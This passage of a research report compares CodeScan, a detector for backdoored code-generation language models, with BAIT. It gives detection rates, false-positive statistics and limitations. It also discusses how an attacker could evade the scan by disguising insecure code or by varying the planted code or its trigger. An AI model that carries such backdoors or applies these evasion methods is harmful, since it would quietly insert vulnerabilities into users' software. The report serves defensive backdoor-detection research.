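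The main comparison was with BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025 as a backdoor detector for general language models. BAIT also tries different first tokens, but it looks for continuations in which the model repeats each token with high probability. This suits a backdoor that always produces the same sentence. In code, file and variable names change from prompt to prompt, so BAIT can miss a recurring flaw. It can also mistake a harmless list of months for a flaw.

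The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of poisoned models found). Yan and colleagues calculated it using only the poisoned models and counted an alarm as correct only if the recovered code had the right weakness. The number of models follows from their precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Poisoned models with the right code recovered | F1 for the three weaknesses | Clean models flagged | Average time |
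|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 2 of 27 (7.4%) | 58 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 | 19 of 27 (70.4%) | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus vulnerability check | 18 of 84 | 0.38, 0.28, 0.27 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check without structural comparison | 77 of 84 | 0.91, 0.98, 0.98 | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 2.9 hours |

CodeScan's average F1 is about 0.98, and it also found all six larger models. In the last row, a language model that looks directly at the 20 continuations does almost as well, which suggests that the structural comparison adds little accuracy and mainly saves time and money. The result for BAIT comes from the developers of a competing method, who adapted BAIT to a task it wasn't designed for and limited each scan to six hours. The time limit doesn't fully explain the result, because BAIT recovered the insecure code in only 36 of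 the 84 models even when given the correct first token.

The scan wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models (7.4%), which is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. That rate is for a scan for one weakness. If each scan had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, scanning a clean model for ten weaknesses would produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. Each alarm comes with the recovered code, which a person can read and look for in the training data.

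#### What CodeScan can miss

CodeScan needs no trigger, but the evaluator must name the weakness and supply suitable prompts. A model that passes the scan for cross-site scripting may still have a backdoor for SQL injection. In the experiments, the prompts came from the same published collection as the poison, so they matched the targeted pattern better than a team's own prompts might.

The tests covered only the completion of unfinished Python programs. An evaluator must also be able to choose the first token of the model's answer. This is easy with a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. But some chat services don't allow it, and a coding agent may take many steps before it writes the relevant line.

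The vulnerability check also introduces errors. Clean models often wrote a server that listened on every network because tutorials do. Yan and colleagues set the checker to ignore the most common form of this code, which they knew differed from their poison. A team scanning an unknown model wouldn't know what the poison looked like, so it would have to choose between more false alarms and possibly missing poisoned code.

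An attacker can also write the insecure code so that the checker misses it. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise one example, and GPT-5.6 Sol then found no vulnerability in it. CodeScan's structural step still recovered the code when given the correct first token, but a person had to recognise the flaw.

Using less poison doesn't seem to help an attacker evade CodeScan. In two tests with one CodeLlama model family, CodeScan recovered the insecure code even at poisoning rates so low that the attack itself seldom worked. Varying the insecure code was more effective for evasion. When the researchers taught one model three versions of the same weakness, CodeScan found two and missed the third, although the second and third versions rarely appeared even with the trigger.

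Most of the poison in these experiments taught a model one short, recurring piece of code. Tran and colleagues trained their models on thousands of different insecure functions and used formatting as the trigger, a kind of trigger that Yan and colleagues did not test. Such a model may have no single first token that leads to the same structure in many programs, so a clean CodeScan result would be weaker evidence that it is not poisoned. Running the prompts in several formatting styles would be a more direct test.
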